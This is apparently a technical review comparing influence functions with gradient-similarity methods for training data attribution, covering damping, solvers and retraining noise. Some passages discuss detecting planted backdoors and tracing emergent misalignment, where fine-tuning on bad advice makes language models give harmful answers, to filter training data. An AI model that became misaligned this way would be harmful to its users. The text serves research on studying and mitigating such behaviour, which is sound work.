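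Later results were less favourable to all three methods. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, cite work from 2025 that averaged scores over all layers and found the dot product, DataInf and LiSSA all poor at detecting harmful data, matching examples to classes and finding planted backdoors in language models. Vitel and Chhabra injected noise into the training data of four language models, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retrained. The middle attention layers gave better scores than the embedding layers, which earlier work had recommended. Adding up ranks or votes from the layers often beat averaging their scores. Both findings support the idea that the weight given to each layer matters, regardless of the matrix between the gradients.

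### Tracing misaligned answers to bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as wrong career advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues traced such answers to examples in the fine-tuning data in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). According to Quirke and colleagues, removing those examples reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more.

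Four of the same researchers later published a direct comparison of EK-FAC and the gradient cosine, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with rank-32 adapters on three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. They asked the resulting models 44 questions, ten times each, and another language model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

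The query weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its score was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers then get weights with opposite signs, which cancels what they have in common, such as being in English. Each experiment removed the 20% of training examples with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tuned the model again, using twelve combinations of random seed and data order.

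After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Randomly removing 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Across the three datasets, the gap between the rates after these two removals was slightly larger with EK-FAC than with gradient cosine similarity, but Paulo and colleagues say the difference was not large.

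This is good evidence that the cosine was nearly as useful for filtering, because Paulo and colleagues measured the effect of removal directly. However, it covers one model, and removing a fifth of the data tests only which examples fall into that fifth. Because the methods agreed and the cosine was much faster, they used only the cosine for ten other models. For most of those models, its scores separated influential from uninfluential examples better than WildGuard's.

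Attribution methods can also be used selectively even when two of them agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a claim about the data and ignore negative results from the others.

Another experiment by Paulo and colleagues shows why matching the kind of example is a weak test. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard told the two apart with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

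In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept EK-FAC but replaced the query's loss gradient with the gradient of an activation that represents a trait such as "evil". Filtering with this query worked better than filtering with standard influence on every dataset and trait. They describe the results of replacing the Hessian with the identity as mixed, and they did not compare against a plain gradient dot product. Still, the result shows that the choice of query can matter a lot when the matrix stays the same, as it did for mislabelled images.

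### Retraining GPT-2 and Llama on subsets

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 more times to compute the LDS. EK-FAC beat TrackStar on this test, but both methods use a curvature matrix. Their table doesn't include plain gradient similarity, although their library, Bergson, implements it as both a dot product and a cosine. EK-FAC scored 0.257, SOURCE scored 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.983, so an additive score can do far better than EK-FAC here.

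The missing row matters because the dot product is often the only method that fits on the available hardware. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could score data for a model of 72 billion parameters with the dot product, but only for models of up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems and one of general instructions. They then trained 100 models on random 70% subsets of each dataset and estimated each example's effect by comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it. TracIn, a first-order method, agreed with these estimates better than LoGra, an influence function computed on compressed gradients, on all three datasets.

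The result is weak support for replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. TracIn used only the last layer's gradients, from between 10 and 15 checkpoints early in training, so it differed from LoGra in more than the matrix. On one set of maths problems, the LDS was 0.0003 for TracIn and −0.003 for LoGra, both effectively zero. The reference estimates were also noisy. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues split the 100 models into two halves, the halves gave estimates of training examples' effects on test examples that agreed poorly.

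### Few steps, few parameters and uniform data

Three features of fine-tuning could explain why gradient similarity sometimes does as well as a curvature method.

Short training has the best theoretical support as a reason why plain gradient similarity can do as well as Hessian-based influence functions. Paulo and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 16, or about 369 steps, with an average step size of roughly 0.00005. Under Bae and colleagues' rule, this gives a damping of about 54, which for Adam is multiplied by the typical size of each parameter's gradient. If an example's gradient entries are around 0.001, a single parameter has a curvature of about 0.000001, while the damping is at least 0.01. Only directions in which many parameters act together could have enough curvature to matter.

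The experimental evidence is consistent but indirect. In Ruis and colleagues' retraining tests, EK-FAC's lead over the dot product was smaller after one epoch than after three, but the models and tasks also differed. A direct test would fine-tune one model for different lengths of time and compare both methods at each length.

The small number of trained parameters is a poor explanation. With rank-1 adapters, the dot product's correlation with exact influence was only 0.50 on the dataset above, so even a tiny set of parameters can have very uneven curvature. The dot product also depends on how an adapter's weights are scaled. Doubling one of the adapter's two thin matrices and halving the other leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it halves the gradient of the first and doubles that of the second. This can reverse the dot product's ranking, while an undamped influence function would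 not be affected.

Uniform data could help gradient similarity in another way. If every example is bad career advice in the same format, the gradients share a large common part, which adds about the same amount to every score and so hardly changes the ranking. Using a curvature matrix to reduce the weight of this part then helps little. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the centred query had already removed much of it. But centring may not be enough in general. When Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the score for an incorrect sentence, K-FAC still clearly beat cosine similarity on grammar.

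This explanation is hard to test on more varied data. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports attempts to remove behaviours such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. The methods included probes, language-model judges and EK-FAC, and for most behaviours none of them beat random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% that the methods selected did not make the model use the phrase less. Where EK-FAC does no better than random removal, the experiment cannot show whether using the identity in place of the Hessian would have been worse.

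## Why curvature helps in some experiments and not in others

An influence function can tie with or lose to a gradient dot product for several reasons. Heavy damping may leave little of the curvature in the score. The experiment may measure the effect of retraining, which an influence function doesn't predict exactly. The retrained models may differ so much by chance that no method clearly beats another. The algorithm that inverts the Hessian may also have stopped too early or diverged.

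### Damping that removes the curvature

The loss of a large network curves far more in some directions than in others. Klochkov and Liu estimate that the largest curvature in the language model Llama-1 is roughly 280 million times the average. Because of this range and the negative eigenvalues of the true Hessian, researchers tend to use heavy damping, which brings the scores closer to the dot product.

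Their measurements suggest that little of the curvature then remains. The squares of Llama-1's eigenvalues add up to only 5.4 times the square of the largest, so at most 55 of its 7 billion directions can have a curvature of 500 or more. With a damping of 5, only those directions get less than about 1% of a flat direction's weight. The ratio is 14 for OPT and 20 for Mistral. The figures for each of the two image classifiers are inconsistent, because the sum of squared eigenvalues can't exceed the largest eigenvalue times the sum of all of them, and here it exceeds that limit by a factor of 74 or more.

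These few steep directions matter only if the gradients have large components along them. Klochkov and Liu suspect that text gradients do, because the steep directions may represent features common to most text. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which weights training data to change a model's behaviour through its internal activations, similarly describes the curvature correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

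If this account is right, curvature should help less when the researcher has already removed the shared content from the query. The experiments on bad advice fit this prediction, but those on grammar fit it less well.

Heavy damping can explain why an influence function ties with the dot product, but not why it does clearly worse. When it does worse, either the damping was too light for the task, as it probably was for Wei and colleagues, or the inverse was inaccurate. A researcher could check whether damping caused a tie by lowering it step by step with an accurate inverse. If the two methods still performed equally well once their rankings clearly differed, damping would not be the reason.

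### The fragility results

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) present the best-known evidence against influence functions in deep learning in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the finished model, and correlated the change in a test example's loss with the influence scores.

Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian for their smallest networks, which classified the 150 flowers of the Iris dataset. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. An approximate inverse Hessian did only slightly worse than the exact one, so approximating the inverse was not the main problem on this dataset. Basu and colleagues blame the quadratic approximation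 of the loss, which became less accurate as networks grew deeper and their curvature increased.

For the test image with the highest loss on MNIST, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, it was below 0.15 for both images tested.

However, each figure for MNIST comes from a single test image. For the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image, so some of the differences between architectures may come from the choice of image. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 0.42 with it and 0.69 without it. Basu and colleagues did not test a gradient dot product, so we can't tell from their results whether dropping the Hessian would have helped.

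Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They point out that Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests. But Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the other layers frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, and influence functions work well for logistic regression no matter how many layers produce the features. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about deep networks.

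Epifano and colleagues' larger experiments agree with the fragility results. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, only the smallest network had a significant correlation. On MNIST, the test loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum that the influence function describes. They attribute the low correlations to the retraining test, though they could not determine exactly where or why it fails.

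### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence functions often fail to predict the results of retraining neural networks. They argue that the scores instead accurately estimate a slightly different quantity, which they identify by splitting the gap between the scores and the retraining results into five parts.

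| Part of the mismatch | Retraining without the example | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | The finished model |
| Distance moved | Unrestricted | Limited by the damping |
| Convergence | Further training also fits the other examples better | Treats the finished model as already optimal |
| Linearisation | The actual change | A straight-line estimate from a tiny change in weight |
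| Solver | No inverse needed | An approximate inverse |

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" splits the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts, and measures each by how far it moves the model's outputs on the training data. All five were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, most of the mismatch came from the starting point of retraining, the penalty on distance from the original weights, and incomplete convergence. Linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

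The parts that dominate come from what the researcher asks the model to do, so Bae and colleagues changed the task to match. The result is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the finished parameters $\theta^s$, it finds the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

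Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output for training example $i$, $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the example to be removed, and setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/N$ removes it. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at the finished model's output. It is never negative, and it is zero if the output stays the same.

Suppose the finished model predicts a boiling point of 80 °C for a training example labelled 78 °C, and the loss is half the squared error. Ordinary training would pull the prediction towards 78. The divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(y-80)^2$, which increases as the prediction $y$ moves away from the model's original 80 in either direction. Continued training therefore can't mask the effect of removing $z$ by fitting the other examples better.

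For a small parameter change $\delta$, the sum of divergences is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Minimising the whole expression gives $\delta = \varepsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$, the parameter change that a damped influence function predicts. If we drop the divergences, the minimiser becomes $\varepsilon g_z/\lambda$, and multiplying it by the query's gradient gives the gradient dot product scaled by $\varepsilon/\lambda$. The dot product therefore corresponds to an objective that penalises moving the parameters but not changing the model's other predictions.

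Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the influence scores with three references. The table shows rank correlations on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
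| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 examples, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.4 in either direction. That may be why retraining from the finished model gives a correlation of 0.58 for one network and −0.51 for another. The agreement with the PBRF is much too consistent to be chance.

Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation for their large language models because a singular Hessian does not determine a unique change in the parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes the PBRF as a response to the original formulation's poor practical results.

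The PBRF is a good reference for checking an approximate inverse but a poor one for deciding whether curvature helps, because the influence function is a first-order approximation to the PBRF and the comparison therefore favors it over the dot product. Someone choosing which documents to delete before retraining still needs a method that predicts the result of retraining.

Influence functions don't always match even the PBRF. Klochkov and Liu compared the two for 25 ImageNet training images and 500 test images. The scores agreed for some training images and were too close to zero to distinguish for others. For the rest, both scores were large but disagreed, perhaps because minimising the PBRF's objective had taken the model too far for a quadratic approximation. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error also rises sharply as more examples are removed. Influence functions should therefore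 be least accurate when half the data is removed, but EK-FAC beat TracIn on FashionMNIST in that setting. So curvature can still help predict the effect of retraining, even though the PBRF differs from retraining.

### Noise in leave-one-out retraining

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the low correlations with retraining. Training runs on the same data produce different models if their random starting points or batch orders differ. Training therefore draws one model from a distribution, and removing an example changes that distribution. The change is usually tiny compared with the spread between runs, so a single retrained model provides almost no information about it.

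One test used a network with three hidden layers that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was close to zero for single runs, but approached 90% when outputs were averaged over hundreds of random seeds. These predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step, rather than from an influence function. In a separate experiment on the same task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training.

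Noise in the reference also makes good and bad methods look alike. Suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 1, and each retraining run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. With $n$ runs per example, a method whose scores correlate with the true effects at $\rho$ has an expected correlation with the measured effects of about

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+100/n}}$$

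The table applies this to two invented methods with true correlations of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Runs per removed example | Better method | Worse method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

If a study removes 50 examples one at a time, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14. With one run per example, the worse method would score higher almost as often as the better one.

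Removing half the data avoids most of this problem. If there are 10,000 training examples and their effects simply add up, the total effect varies between random halves with a standard deviation of about 50 times one example's typical effect, which is five times the noise. Even with one training run per half, a method's measured correlation would be 98% of its true correlation. This may be why the LDS separates methods that leave-one-out retraining doesn't distinguish.

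The LDS compares only average outputs, but a training example can matter in other ways. In a one-dimensional regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour barely changed the average but made the predictions much more uncertain. The researchers therefore also compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

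Mlodozeniec and colleagues took 20 random subsets, each missing 10% of the data, and ranked them once by how much the omission changed the average output and once by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for the concrete network and 11% for MNIST, about what random rankings would give. Using the full Hessian instead of a block-diagonal one made a visible difference only when they scored methods by Wasserstein distance. They did not include the gradient dot product. An LDS based on averages may miss some of what a better matrix adds, though 20 subsets are few. Hong and colleagues did find a difference in the ordinary LDS.

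They also prove that influence functions can arise from ordinary training without a convex loss. If the step sizes shrink suitably, training converges to a local minimum, and some further conditions hold, the effect that unrolled differentiation computes approaches the influence function plus a part that lies entirely in directions with zero curvature. In their experiments, this extra part barely affected predictions because the query's gradient had almost no component in those directions. The proof covers the long-run limit, so it isn't evidence against the dot product after a few steps.

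Noise can hide a real advantage or create a false one, but it shouldn't consistently favour the same method. It could explain the small, inconsistent differences in Yang and colleagues' removal test, but not why the dot product beat the influence function on all twelve of Hanawa and colleagues' identical class tests, which involved no retraining to measure the effect of removal. Using more random seeds would test the noise explanation directly by making the reference more precise. If the gap between two methods then stayed near zero, the methods would be about equally accurate.

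### LiSSA settings that converge

Researchers often choose LiSSA's settings with little guidance. Klochkov and Liu derive them by treating LiSSA as stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function whose minimum is the damped inverse Hessian times the gradient. They use the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, with largest eigenvalue $h_{\max}$ and a trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) $\mathrm{Tr}(G)$. With damping $\lambda$, the step size $\alpha$, batch size $B$ and number of rounds $T$ are

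$$\alpha = \frac{1}{h_{\max}+\lambda}, \qquad B \ge \frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{h_{\max}}, \qquad T \approx \frac{2}{\alpha\lambda}$$

The steepest direction limits the step size $\alpha$, and the flattest directions determine the number of rounds, because each round removes only a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the remaining error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$.

LiSSA's batch size matters because a small batch can have much steeper curvature than the whole dataset. ResNet-18's curvature eigenvalues add up to about 14,500, and the largest is about 270. If one image had all of that curvature along a single direction, a batch containing only that image would be about 54 times as steep as the whole dataset is in its steepest direction. A step size suited to the whole dataset would then overshoot badly. Klochkov and Liu construct a classification task in which LiSSA's average estimate converges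 while the expected squared error of a single run grows without limit. When they ran LiSSA on ResNet-18 for 1,000 rounds, the average of ten runs with batches of 10 images converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data.

The table gives their recommendations for a damping of 5. The last column applies the same formula to a damping of 0.01, the value Wei and colleagues used.

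| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Rounds, damping 5 | Rounds, damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 | 54,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 | 94,000 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 | 156,000 |
| Llama-1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 | 1,120,000 |

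The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a mistake, because the formula and the paper's own measurements give about 87. For language models, a single passage of ordinary length is enough.

Klochkov and Liu also list a step size of 0.003 for the OPT model in their comparison of paraphrased sentences, three times the value they recommend. At a curvature of 780, each round would multiply the error along the steepest direction by about −1.36, so LiSSA should have diverged. Their results look sensible, so either the listed step size is a misprint or the curvature was lower on the text they used.

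Each round of LiSSA takes three forward passes and one backward pass, so running hundreds of thousands of rounds is rarely practical. Large damping reduces the number of rounds needed, but it also brings the scores closer to the gradient dot product. The ten rounds in Kwon and colleagues' comparison may be too few to test whether curvature helps.

Poor solver settings can't explain every case where influence functions lose to gradient similarity. Approximating the inverse Hessian reduced accuracy only slightly in Basu and colleagues' Iris networks, and solver error was small in most of the networks that Bae and colleagues studied. Pruthi and colleagues inverted the last layer's Hessian directly, and the influence function still found fewer mislabelled images than TracIn. For larger models, a researcher can check the solver by multiplying its answer by the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which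 should give back the original gradient. If it does and the influence function still loses, solver error is not the cause.

### Which explanations compete

The main disagreement is about why the correlations with retraining are near zero. Bae and colleagues argue that an influence function predicts the PBRF, not the result of retraining from scratch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it can predict the average result of retraining, but that a single run is too noisy to show this. Repeating Bae and colleagues' MNIST experiment with hundreds of runs per deleted example would help to test these explanations. If the correlations for ResNet-20 rose well above zero, noise would account for much of the mismatch. If they stayed near zero, the difference between the PBRF and retraining would be the better explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, since the noise may be larger in some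 networks and the difference in starting point larger in others.

Solver error is a third possible explanation for the same low correlations. Bae and colleagues' measurements are evidence against it for small networks, where the PBRF agreed well with LiSSA. They don't rule it out for language models with billions of parameters, where the solver needs many more rounds and nobody can compute an exact inverse for comparison.

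Damping is compatible with all the other explanations but makes them harder to separate. With a fixed number of LiSSA rounds, raising the damping improves convergence, shortens the training run that the score corresponds to and brings the ranking closer to the dot product's, so any of these changes could explain an improvement. To rule out convergence as the cause, an experiment that varies the damping has to use more rounds when the damping is low, or a solver whose accuracy doesn't depend on damping.
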